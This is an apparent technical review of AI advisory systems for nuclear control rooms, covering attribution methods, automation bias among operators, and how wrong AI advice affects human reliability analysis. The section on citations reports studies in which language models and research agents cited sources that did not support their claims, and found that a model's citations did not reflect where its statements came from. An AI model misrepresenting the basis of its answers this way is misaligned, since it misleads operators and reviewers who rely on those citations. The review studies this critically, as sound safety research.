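Suppose a network gives a leak probability of 10% with no readings, 60% with the tank level alone, 40% with the return flow alone, and 90% with both. The tank level adds 50 points whether it comes first or second, so its score is 50. The return flow adds 30 points either way, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

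These scores describe the network and are not direct evidence about the plant. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, notes that SHAP and similar methods correlate inputs with outputs without revealing the model's internal workings. If the return-flow meter is stuck high, it will still score 30, and the leak diagnosis will look just as well supported. In the thermal-barrier network described earlier, which may have used the tank level to infer the time, the tank level would also get a high score whether the network had learned the physics of a leak or the timetable of the simulations.

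Attribution can still help a developer or reviewer find inputs that influenced the advice but should not have. For example, a leak diagnosis that depends heavily on the turbine hall temperature deserves a closer look. For an operator, a ranked list of sensors mainly suggests which instruments to verify. It does not explain how a leak would produce those readings or why a rival explanation fails.

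Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, describe a trade-off in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are the hardest to explain. PRO-AID may avoid this trade-off by building physics into the model, at least for pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, whose physics engineers know well enough to do this.

### Citations that look right

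Document assistants usually cite a retrieved passage as the basis for each statement. The reader can open that passage, but a citation can mislead in several ways.

**The source is real but does not support the claim.** *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on unsolved biomedical questions and checked whether the papers they cited supported what they had written. An AI judge rated 3,342 genuine citations from the model DeepSeek-V4 and found that 41% fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it, and 13% did not support it. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 30%, 50% and 20%. A second AI judge put the unsupported share lower, at 8% for DeepSeek-V4 and 13% for Qwen3.6. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support deeper in a paper.

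*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI agents that write research reports. In its fact check of the cited claims, OpenAI's models scored 39% to 59%, Google's scored 45% to 49%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%. Providers whose models cited more tended to score lower. All three companies have since released stronger models. A plant's library is smaller and tidier than the open web, so a plant assistant may well do better, but its developer would have to measure this on the plant's own documents.

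A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

**The cited procedure may be out of date.** An answer can match the cited passage word for word even though the passage comes from revision 6 and the plant now uses revision 7. A checker that only compares the claim with the passage will approve it. The fix is mostly outside the language model. The search should cover only documents in force for the operator's unit, and the screen should show the document number and revision so that the operator can compare them with the controlled copy.

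**The answer leaves out a caution.** In a small example from Lee, a model trained on reactor documents generated the explanation that a certain water level let the jet pumps operate "effectively and efficiently". A modified version of the model generated a more important reason, which was to prevent damage to the pumps. Checking each sentence of the first answer against its source might not reveal this omission. To catch it, a tester has to start from the source, list its cautions and conditions, and check which ones appear in the answer.

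A developer should report two rates: the share of claims that their sources support, and the share of required cautions that the answer includes. If an answer makes eight claims, all supported, but omits one of two required cautions, it scores 100% on the first rate and 50% on the second. For procedure steps, the simplest way to avoid omitting a caution is to show the original text, cautions included, instead of a summary.

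### Looking inside a reactor-safety model

Lee tried to trace answers further back, to the individual units, or "neurons", inside a language model. Lee took a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only a billion parameters and fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs about boiling water reactors, which GPT-4o had written from technical documents. Lee kept a fifth of the 1,304 pairs for testing.

Lee then compared the average activity of each neuron in the final processing layer before and after the training, and picked the six that had changed most. Finally, Lee switched these neurons off, one at a time and then all together, and measured the effect on the answers with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

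Fine-tuning raised the average BLEU score from 0.027 to 0.150, and switching off all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant but reversed only about 9% of the gain from training, which supports a much weaker claim than Lee's conclusion that domain expertise can be traced to a small, verifiable set of components. Lee also reports no test in which six randomly chosen neurons were switched off, so the drop may not be specific to these six.

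The roles that Lee assigns to single neurons are even less certain. Lee calls one the "procedural logic neuron" because, with it switched off, the model gave a nonsensical answer about when to move from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines. Switching off that neuron alone made no statistically significant difference across the whole test set. BLEU cannot establish the neuron's role either, since it measures wording and not factual accuracy, as Lee acknowledges.

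The study shows that the method can run on a small model with reactor questions. It covers only one layer of one model, and Lee says other designs, sizes and document collections need testing. Lee's larger aim is an auditable link from source documents through the model's internal computations to its final output. Six neurons that account for a tenth of an improvement in wording fall far short of that aim, so for now the basis of a language model's advice has to come from things outside the model that people can inspect.

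### A suspected leak, traced

Suppose an advisory system combines a physics-based diagnosis like PRO-AID's with a document search. At 14:20 it reports a probable leak in the thermal barrier of reactor coolant pump B. The plant, its readings and its procedure are invented. Each 1% of level in the cooling-water tank equals 20 gallons.

| Part of the basis | What the system gives |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Leak of about 3 gallons a minute into the cooling water; 90% likely |
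| Readings at 14:10 | Flow into the barrier 40.0 gallons a minute; flow out 40.0; tank level 52.0% |
| Readings at 14:20 | Flow in 40.0; flow out 43.0; tank level 53.5% |
| Document | Procedure CC-12, revision 7, step 4: isolate the barrier's cooling line. Caution: first confirm that seal injection is running |
| Inference | Outflow exceeds inflow by 3 gallons a minute. The tank gained 30 gallons in ten minutes, which is the same rate. A leak explains both |
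| Rival explanation | The outflow meter reads high, and a makeup valve is also letting water into the tank |
| Missing evidence | The radiation monitor on the cooling water has been out of service since 13:40 |
| Check | Confirm that the makeup valve is shut, and ask for a cooling-water sample |

The operator can redo the arithmetic in a few seconds. The matching flow and tank readings are strong evidence because they come from different instruments, and the rival explanation requires two faults at once. That explanation is still possible, and the crew can test it by looking at the makeup valve.

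The sample is the better check because its result does not depend on the flow meter or the tank gauge. Reactor water carries radioactive material, so a leak should raise the radioactivity of the cooling water. If the sample showed no rise, the crew would have a reason to reopen the diagnosis, though a very early sample could miss a small leak.

In many pressurized water reactors, the thermal barrier and injected water both cool the pump's seals. Isolating the barrier while the injection is off could overheat the seals. An assistant could therefore diagnose the fault correctly and cite the right revision of the right procedure, but still recommend a damaging action if it left out the caution and shortened the step to "isolate the cooling line."

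### On the screen and in the record

An operator dealing with a leak needs only part of this material, but someone investigating a wrong diagnosis six months later may need all of it and more.

| | On the screen | In the stored record |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Conclusion, confidence and main rival | The exact text shown, the time it appeared, and the full ranking of faults |
| Readings | The few that decided the matter, with times | Every input, including missing and doubtful values |
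| Documents | Number, revision, and the step with its cautions | The text of every passage retrieved, including those not cited |
| Inference | Two or three steps in plain words | Residuals, thresholds, prior probabilities and calculations |
| System | A warning if conditions are outside the tested range | Versions of the model, prompt, settings and document library |
| Follow-up | The next check | What the crew checked and did, and what turned out to be wrong |

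Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload them. Walker and colleagues built a maintenance display that avoids this by offering different levels of detail to different users. They also recommend a "trust but verify" approach because they observed that nuclear staff do not rely on a single source of data. In their survey at a 2023 conference, respondents seemed likely to act on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the display gave them enough information to trust it. This supports giving evidence priority over the model's inner workings on the display, although people can also feel comfortable with wrong advice. Studies of whether explanations lead to better decisions have had mixed results so far. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning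 and Jamieson (2019) found benefits for automation of single components but not for automation that carried out procedures.

The record has to include the advice as the crew saw it, because a language model may word its answer differently when asked again, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

The plant should also keep the inputs and scores from periods when the system gave no advice. If a leak went unreported for an hour, an investigator would need these records to tell whether the sensors showed nothing unusual, the model scored the leak just below its threshold, or the system had stopped running.

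## What do operators do when the advice is wrong?

Wrong advice and missing advice can both mislead a crew, and the term automation bias covers both kinds of error. Suppose the thermal barrier of a reactor coolant pump is leaking. If the system diagnoses a faulty flow meter instead, and the crew sends a technician to the meter and leaves the leak alone, the crew has made an error of commission, because it followed wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. If the system reports nothing, and the crew assumes all is well and overlooks the rising tank level, the crew has made an error of omission.

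*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured the two errors in 80 undergraduates. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a moving target centered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over about 67 minutes, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

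| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |

The aid helped overall because it was usually right. The students who used it did not trust it very much, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Warning operators that a system makes mistakes is therefore probably weak protection. However, the students had only a few minutes of practice and nothing at stake, so these rates are little evidence of how often a trained crew would follow wrong advice.

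### How the two errors arise

People monitor automation less well when other tasks overload them, according to the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, December 2025), a review of how operators cope with failing digital equipment. The review adds that a good record makes this worse because people come to depend on the automation. Time pressure also discourages checking. An operator who expects the reactor to trip in five minutes has a reason to act on a plausible diagnosis instead of waiting for a water sample. An operator who is concentrating on one urgent problem is also less likely to notice a second one that the system has missed.

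Past reliability affects the two errors differently. In a single control room, the rare-fault system in the earlier example would miss a fault only about once in 137 years, so no crew could learn from experience to doubt it when it gives no alert. Most of its alerts would be false, and crews might learn to dismiss them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the experiment did not test omissions.

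Even a crew that checks the AI's advice can miss an error if the advice and the display rely on the same faulty data. The NRC review gives the example of a tank with sensors for its level and outflow, where software calculates the inflow from those two readings. If the level sensor drifts upward, the calculated inflow rises too, so the screen shows a tank filling because more water is entering than leaving, and nothing looks wrong. With a third sensor on the inflow, the operator would see a rising level but equal flows, and would have a reason to suspect the level sensor. Reising and Sanderson tested this with 44 college students who ran a simulated pasteurizer. Three of the four groups diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly; the exception had both a graphical display and the full set of sensors. An AI that read the same two tank sensors would reach the same wrong conclusion as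 the display, and a crew that compared the two would find no discrepancy.

A colleague may not help much either. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on AI in nuclear risk review, cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Two operators who read the same message may look for the same leak, and each may assume that the other has checked. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) reports that shift technical advisors, who are meant to stand back, did not improve the general performance of crews in a study with Swedish operators, plausibly because they joined in and took on tasks from the shift supervisor. The advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room. A plant might get a similar benefit by having one person look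 at the instruments before seeing the AI's advice, although Bye's observation did not involve an AI.

### What nuclear operators did in simulators

The nuclear experiment closest to a test of wrong AI advice used a computerized procedure. For each step, the software compared plant data with the required condition and displayed a green tick if the condition was met or a red cross if it was not. The researchers made some of these evaluations wrong. According to Bye, the participants caught the false crosses but not the false ticks. This is probably because a false cross interrupts the work and gives people a reason to look, while a false tick lets them carry on.

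The participants in that test were non-licensed operators at a training center. Bye writes that in a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, "the crew checked everything", as the plant's written rules and training required. This is encouraging, but Bye gives no participant numbers or detection rates for either study. Bye also asks how so much checking affects workload, and cites a Korean study in which confirming computerized steps added to the shift supervisor's work.

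*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested one crew of two licensed operators in simulated losses of reactor cooling water. The instruments were accurate in two scenarios and falsely showed normal conditions in four others, two of which involved a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The core had enough cooling every time, though automatic safety systems took some of the protective actions. The operators noticed that some readings did not respond properly to their actions, and during one scenario's review they joked that it could be a cyberattack. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between true and false readings, but with only one crew, that is very weak evidence of no difference.

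The operators' account of their work is more informative than the ratings. They told Adams and colleagues that their job was to follow the procedures and stabilize the plant, and that diagnosis normally came afterward. A crew that works this way may be less vulnerable to a wrong diagnosis, because its next step depends on the symptoms. But it would lose that protection if an AI's confident diagnosis led it to leave the procedure or choose the wrong one.

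Licensed operators are not immune to bias. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) re-analyzed simulations in which five licensed crews faced emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover, and found signs of bias in their decisions. An AI's advice would also be most tempting in such situations.

Decision aids can help operators when they work. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at Halden in which nuclear operators diagnosed faults better with a system called DISKET than without it. Lee and Seong (2009), in *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance*, found that aids reduced errors and workload, most visibly in complex situations with a lot of information to handle. A plant that rejected all such aids because they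 are sometimes wrong would lose these benefits. However, none of these studies measured what a risk analyst would most want to know, which is how often a licensed crew follows a wrong AI diagnosis.

### Plausible but false readings

NUREG/CR-7264 is the best nuclear evidence on what operators do with information that looks right but is wrong, although it is mostly about failing instruments, not AI, and updates a draft from 2010. In its most realistic experiment, at Halden, two crews each worked through five accident scenarios on a simulator. One scenario had sound instruments and the other four had missing or incorrect readings.

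The crews noticed the bad readings in most scenarios, but missed some when they were busy with the details of a procedure or with parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed instruments. Typically, they noticed because someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, which then tested it against other instruments. In some cases the crew took an action, such as opening a valve, and the reading did not change as it should have. The false readings caused confusion and delay, and sometimes led crews to the wrong procedure. With only two crews, the researchers did not calculate detection rates.

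Wrong indications have also misled operators at real plants. In June 2006, software at St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida calculated a feedwater flow slightly below the true one. This made the reactor's indicated power too low, and an operator raised the actual power above the licensed limit. The error was small enough to look normal. At Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois, a sensor that directly indicated a relief valve's position failed and showed the valve as closed when it was open. The operators were surprised when the pool that receives the valve's steam heated up.

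The absence of alarms also misled operators. At one plant, the main alarm panel locked up and the crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator found the fault only because an alarm appeared on a separate printer and the matching window on the panel stayed dark. The plant had not trained its operators to check the panel routinely or given them a procedure for when it failed. An advisory AI that stops running could cause the same error of omission, unless the screen shows whether it is still receiving and processing data.

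The review also examines 22 ways the controller for a main feedwater valve could fail. Five would end automatic control of the valve without sounding an alarm, and another eight would leave no sign in the control room. The NRC therefore recommends that designers trace each instrument failure to what the operator would see. This method would work equally well for an AI's inputs.

Most of the other experiments in the review used students and very simple simulations, and the review warns that skilled crews in a full control room may behave differently. The NRC has tried to address this limitation in a separate series of experiments. It tested novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator to validate the findings.

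### Wrong advice to doctors and pilots

Medical studies provide better numbers. Stein cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy at reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers altered the computer's interpretation to make it wrong.

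These results come from qualified or nearly qualified people, so automation bias is not limited to beginners. But a clinician reading a case works alone from a fixed set of facts. A reactor crew has several people, written procedures and new evidence coming in from the plant, all of which should help it catch a mistake. The crew may also have to handle many alarms at once, which the clinicians did not.

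Aviation experiments come closer to that pressure. According to Stein, pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not. Reactor crews usually have longer to decide than pilots, who may have only seconds. But the pilots' failure to predict their own behavior is a reason to observe crews in a simulator rather than ask them in a questionnaire whether they would follow bad advice.

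### Do displayed confidence and explanations help?

A confidence figure can help operators decide what to check, but only if wrong advice tends to come with low confidence. In the earlier example of 300 answers, the system was wrong 40 times at 90% confidence and 40 times at 60%. A crew that carefully checked every answer at 60% and accepted the rest would still act on half of the wrong answers. The crew might also accept those wrong answers more readily than if the screen had shown no figure.

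There is little evidence on how nuclear operators respond to such figures. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments, then under way, on whether color-coding a language model's confidence changes operators' behavior, trust and eye movements. It also notes that researchers have not yet studied the particular risks of nuclear operation in relation to trust in language models.

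The argument for explanations is that people can find flaws in advice when they can see the reasons for it. Yamani and colleagues cite work in which transparency reduced the negative effects of perceived risk on people's use of automation, and the Halden experiments described earlier found that transparency had benefits when single components were automated. But explanations can also make advice more persuasive. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) notes that accurate explanations may build trust and make operators more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. An explanation that increases agreement with every recommendation would also make operators more likely to accept wrong ones.

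In the clinical study, clinicians' accuracy was 9.1 points below their unaided level when the biased AI explained its advice and 11.3 points below when it did not. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Stein concludes that current forms of explanation are not a reliable safeguard.

That conclusion seems right for explanations that only describe what influenced the model, but it may be too broad for a display that gives the operator something to test. A message such as "The pattern of readings suggests a faulty meter" is hard to dispute. If the message is instead "The meter reads 3 gallons a minute too high, so the tank level should not be rising," the operator can test it by looking at the tank level. The clinical result does not show whether crews would make that check during an upset.

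### Four remedies and what they cost

The times below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| The crew commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | Following wrong advice | Several minutes, or much longer in a complex event |
| The display shows rival diagnoses | Following wrong advice | Seconds to read; minutes to test one |
| The crew checks an independent indication | Following wrong advice; missed faults only if checks are routine | About ten minutes per alert |
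| Training includes wrong and missing advice | Both | A few hours a year, but none during an event |

Stein recommends that, for any finding that matters for safety, a qualified reviewer form an initial judgment before seeing the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. In the medical studies that Stein reviews, however, clinicians answered before consulting the computer and still changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

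In a control room, the delay may be a bigger objection. Bye plots crews' diagnosis times on scales of about 7 to 17 minutes for typical accidents and 10 to 43 minutes for complex ones. Hiding the advice until the crew had finished its diagnosis would lose most of the time the AI was meant to save. A workable compromise might be for the supervisor to spend less than a minute naming a provisional cause and one reading that supports it before opening the advice. Early warnings need to be exempt, because a crew can't diagnose a fault it hasn't noticed.

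*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that shows the most likely fault, the alternatives with their confidence levels, the systems that contributed to the diagnosis, and the time left before a trip. It also checks whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the matching procedure. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators. The alternatives appear only when the operator clicks on the main diagnosis, which is questionable because a busy operator who already believes the diagnosis has little reason to click. Showing the strongest alternative at all times would take a line of screen space.

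**Checking an independent indication** has the strongest nuclear evidence of the four, since the Halden crews exposed false readings by comparing them with other instruments. At ten minutes each, checking the 160 alerts a year from the twenty systems in the earlier example would take about 27 hours, some of it when the crew had more urgent work. In an emergency, a sensible rule would reserve the full check for steps that are hard to undo or that reduce cooling.

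An alert prompts operators to check for a fault, but they get no prompt when the AI misses one, so they have to keep making their regular rounds of the panels as if the AI were not there. These rounds take no more time than they do now, but the plant cannot count them as time the AI has saved.

Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that training works better when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when they are only warned that failures happen. The NRC review also cites evidence that practicing manual operation significantly improved recovery when automation failed. The simulator may be the only place where an operator sees the AI miss a rare fault. If six five-person crews each spent two extra hours on this training twice a year, it would take 120 person-hours a year, plus the instructors' time.

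The scenarios also need to include correct advice. Crews who met only bad advice in training would learn to reject it all, and the cadets and the public in *What is Human in Judgment?* already tended to reject advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers there similarly recommend evaluating how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

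Stein adds that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the result, while merely complying with a procedure did not reduce errors in the same way. The plant crew that checked everything was following a written rule, which seems to contradict this. But the plant had also trained its operators to treat that rule as a way of working, and one follow-up study can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the training.

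### Skill and vigilance over years of use

In the longer term, crews may stop practicing the diagnosis they need when the AI fails. Advisory AI doesn't control equipment, so operators would keep their skill at running the plant by hand, but they could lose the habit of scanning the panels, forming several explanations and ruling out the wrong ones.

NUREG/CR-7264 describes how people lose awareness when automation takes over a task, which makes it hard for them to take the task back. It also reports on a control room where a computerized system had cut the work of running the emergency procedures from three people to one or two. When researchers made the system fail in a simulator, the crews still managed to return to paper and the older displays. But they were new to the computerized system, and the failure came early in the scenario. NUREG/CR-7264 suggests that the change might have been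 much harder for a crew that normally worked with the computer.

Human factors researchers disagree about how general the problem is. The usual theory predicts that more automation improves routine work but worsens people's response when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator and concluded that the trade-off did not apply to such complex work. Critics replied that the study relied on subjective measures of operators' performance and awareness, and may have been too small to detect an effect. The automation in the experiment carried out procedures rather than giving advice. A simulator study also cannot show how five years of daily use would affect operators.

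Stein's paper is about those slower effects in a different job, that of analysts and regulators who use AI to review risk assessments over months. They have time to check, several layers of review, and a duty to write down their reasons. Stein sees a danger that reviewers who find the AI usually right will gradually check less, lose fluency in doing the work themselves, and assume that somebody else has checked. Stein asks whether anyone will catch the AI's errors.

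Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of this gradual decline in nuclear review, and draws instead on medicine, aviation and the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system misclassified them. Those decisions took seconds or minutes. Nobody in these cases measured how a reviewer's checking changed over two years with a reliable AI, so the decline is a reasonable forecast but has not yet been shown.

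Some of the forecast should apply to a control room. Operators on quiet shifts also see months of correct output and can lose a skill they rarely use. The safeguards are harder to apply, because a crew in an emergency has no second department to review its diagnosis and no week to reconsider it. The crew does get feedback sooner, since an operator who acts on a wrong diagnosis may see within minutes that pressure is not recovering, while a reviewer's mistake can stay hidden in a report for years.

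Stein proposes countering skill loss by doing selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule. Control rooms are already partly set up for this, because crews train regularly in simulators and plants have had to train them to manage without the safety parameter display since the 1980s. An instructor could switch off the advisory AI for some sessions and compare the crew's diagnoses with those from earlier years, which would reveal a decline before the crew needed the skill in the plant.

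## How does wrong advice enter a human reliability analysis?

A human reliability analysis (HRA) can treat wrong advice as a condition that makes the crew more likely to fail at a task. The analyst then needs to know how often the advice is wrong and how often the crew fails when it is. Tests of the AI can measure the first rate, but the second depends on people, and there is much less evidence for it.

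### From a task to a probability

The analyst starts by defining a failure precisely, for example "after a relief valve sticks open, the crew fails to close the backup valve within 30 minutes". *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes how the NRC's method turns such a definition into a human error probability (HEP).

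The analyst writes the accident as a story with a timeline, including any information that could mislead the crew. The analyst then picks out the critical tasks, which the crew must get right for the whole action to succeed. Each task can fail in up to five ways. The crew may miss the cue, misunderstand the situation, choose the wrong response, carry out the right one badly, or fail to coordinate with another team. At Three Mile Island, the crew's main failure was misunderstanding the situation, because they believed the valve had shut.

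Next, the analyst rates the conditions that affect each kind of failure, using a list of 20 factors. Three of these set a base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The others, such as training and procedures, multiply it. A separate calculation covers crews that do the right thing too late:

HEP = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P_c is the chance that the crew fails even with enough time, and P_t is the chance that the crew needs more time than it has.

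Wrong advice can raise both. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes, and the time it needs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. It will be late about 0.1% of the time. If it first spends ten minutes on a wrong diagnosis, it will be late about 16% of the time, even though it caught the mistake.

### What three methods can represent

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places IDHEAS-ECA in a line of methods that began with THERP (the technique for human error rate prediction) and continued with SPAR-H (the standardized plant analysis risk-human reliability analysis). All three can include AI advice, though none was built around it.

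| Method | How the analyst gets an HEP | Where AI advice could fit |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Split the task into small steps and look up an error probability for each | An added step, in which the aid is right or wrong and the operator accepts or rejects it |
| SPAR-H | Multiply a standard HEP by factors for stress, time, complexity and experience | More time and less complexity when the advice is right, and the reverse when it is wrong |
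| IDHEAS-ECA | Rate the conditions behind each of the five kinds of failure | Misleading information, an opaque system, or no instruction to check |

THERP is strongest on simple steps, such as reading an indicator. *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system* (Lee, Kim and Seong, 2008), a study of operator aids, took error rates from the THERP handbook. A skilled operator with a normal workload misreads an analog indicator 3 times in 1,000 and a digital one once in 1,000. In a fast-changing situation with a heavy workload, the rates are five times higher. Lee and colleagues had no such rates for diagnostic aids, so they had to assume them.

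SPAR-H lowers the human error probability when the crew has spare time, multiplying it by 0.1 for "extra time" and by 0.01 for "expansive time". An AI that warned the crew early could therefore cut the calculated probability tenfold. This reduction is justified only when the warning is right, because a wrong diagnosis can use up the time that the early warning gained. An analyst would need to run the method once for correct advice and once for wrong advice.

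IDHEAS-ECA comes closest to describing the problem. Its base probability of human error is 0.3 when key information is misleading or inaccurate, and 0.01 when the crew knows that a source may be temporarily unreliable. The base probability is multiplied by 2 if the staff cannot predict how a system will behave, and by 30 if the procedure gives no guidance to seek confirming data when the data may mislead. The 0.01 for an unreliable source therefore rises to 0.3 if the procedure doesn't tell the crew to check it. On these figures, a written instruction to look at a second instrument can reduce the probability of error more than a large improvement in the AI. However, an analyst who has already chosen 0.3 for misleading information should be wary of also multiplying it by 30, because Xing and colleagues warn against counting the same condition twice.

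### Wrong actions that the model left out

Risk analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which the crew fails to do something the plant needs, from errors of commission, in which it does something that makes matters worse, such as stopping a working pump. Psychologists use the terms differently, so a crew that accepts wrong advice to do nothing makes an error of commission in their sense but an error of omission in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

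The human failures in a PRA are generally errors of omission. Xing and colleagues tell analysts to search for errors of commission too, especially where an action would disable a system the plant needs and the crew would have a well-intentioned reason to take it. Typical reasons are competing goals or a poor understanding of the consequences. An AI's recommendation can give the crew a reason that did not exist when the analysts built the PRA.

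For example, a PRA may include the crew's failure to start emergency injection by hand when the automatic start fails, but not the crew's stopping injection that works. Now suppose an AI wrongly reports that the cooling system is about to fill completely, and recommends cutting the injection. With invented numbers, let a leak that needs injection occur once in 100 reactor-years. The AI gives this bad recommendation in 1% of such leaks, the crew follows it 10% of the time, and in 10% of those cases it fails to restore the injection before the core is damaged:

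0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ core-damaging accidents per reactor-year

That is small, but it is as large as the lowest NRC threshold for a change in risk and comes from a single bad recommendation. An analyst who only adjusted the HEPs already in the PRA would miss it. An analyst can find such paths by listing every action that the AI could recommend and working out what each would do to the plant if the recommendation were wrong. The list is short for a system that reports only the size of one kind of leak, but it may be endless for a general assistant.

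### The break-even error rate

For a task that is already in the PRA, the effect of advice follows from a simple average. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, h_c the HEP when the advice is correct, and h_w the HEP when it is wrong. Then

HEP with advice = (1 − p)·h_c + p·h_w

The advice helps only if this is lower than h₀, the HEP without advice. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

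p* = (h₀ − h_c) / (h_w − h_c)

For example, if h₀ = 0.01, h_c = 0.003 and h_w = 0.3, correct advice cuts the crew's probability of failure by 70%, while wrong advice makes failure 30 times as likely as with no advice. The break-even error rate for the advice is then 0.007 / 0.297, or about 2.4%. The HEP falls from 0.01 to about 0.006 if the advice is wrong 1% of the time, but rises to about 0.018 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

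The model that Lee and colleagues used helps explain why so few errors cancel the benefit. They let r be the chance that a crew with a wrong diagnosis changes it after correct advice, and q the chance that a crew with a correct diagnosis keeps it despite wrong advice. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

h_c = h₀(1 − r) and h_w = 1 − (1 − h₀)q

Setting r to 0.70 and q to about 0.71 gives the illustrative values. The crew is about as good at resisting bad advice as at accepting good advice, yet it would make more mistakes with advice than without it if more than 2.4% of the advice were wrong. This is because the unaided crew is right 99 times in 100, so for every case in which advice could correct a mistake, there are 99 in which it could cause one.

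The better a crew already is at a task, the more accurate an AI has to be to help. Even if correct advice removed every error (h_c = 0), p* would be only h₀ / h_w, or 3.3% in this example. For an easier task with an unaided HEP of 0.001 and the same h_w, it would be 0.33%. An AI that is right 94% of the time, the figure Bye doubted was relevant to nuclear control, could help only if the unaided HEP were above 0.018.

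The formula also needs a third term if the AI sometimes gives no advice. Suppose it gives no advice in 10% of cases, wrong advice in 1% and right advice in the rest. If the crew treats silence as no information and fails at its usual rate of 0.01, the overall HEP is about 0.0067. If the crew takes silence as reassurance and fails at a rate of 0.05, the overall HEP is about 0.0107, slightly higher than the 0.01 without the AI.

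### When errors cluster in hard scenarios

Using a single p assumes that wrong advice is equally likely in every situation. But an AI is more likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, which tend to be hard for the crew too. The invented numbers below split the same task into easy and hard scenarios. The averages for the first three rows are the same as before.

| | Easy (90% of cases) | Hard (10% of cases) | All cases |
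|---|---|---|---|
| HEP without advice | 0.0020 | 0.0820 | 0.0100 |
| HEP with correct advice | 0.0006 | 0.0246 | 0.0030 |
| HEP with wrong advice | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Result if 1% of advice is wrong everywhere | 0.0031 | 0.0319 | 0.0060 |
| Result if 0.1% is wrong in easy cases and 9.1% in hard ones | 0.0008 | 0.0906 | 0.0098 |

The AI is wrong 1% of the time overall in both of the last two rows. When its errors cluster, nearly all of the benefit disappears, and the crew does worse in the hard scenarios than it would alone. If a developer reports only the 1%, the analyst can't tell these two systems apart. Spreading the errors evenly does raise the HEP in easy cases from 0.0020 to 0.0031, but that matters less because the crew rarely fails there.

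### From an HEP to core damage, and back to accuracy

To see whether a change in an HEP matters, the analyst puts it back into the accident sequence. The usual measure is core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Suppose a relief valve sticks open once in 100 reactor-years, and the plant's other protection fails one time in ten if the crew does not close the backup valve. With f for the first number and b for the second, the change in CDF is

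ΔCDF = f × b × (HEP with advice − h₀)

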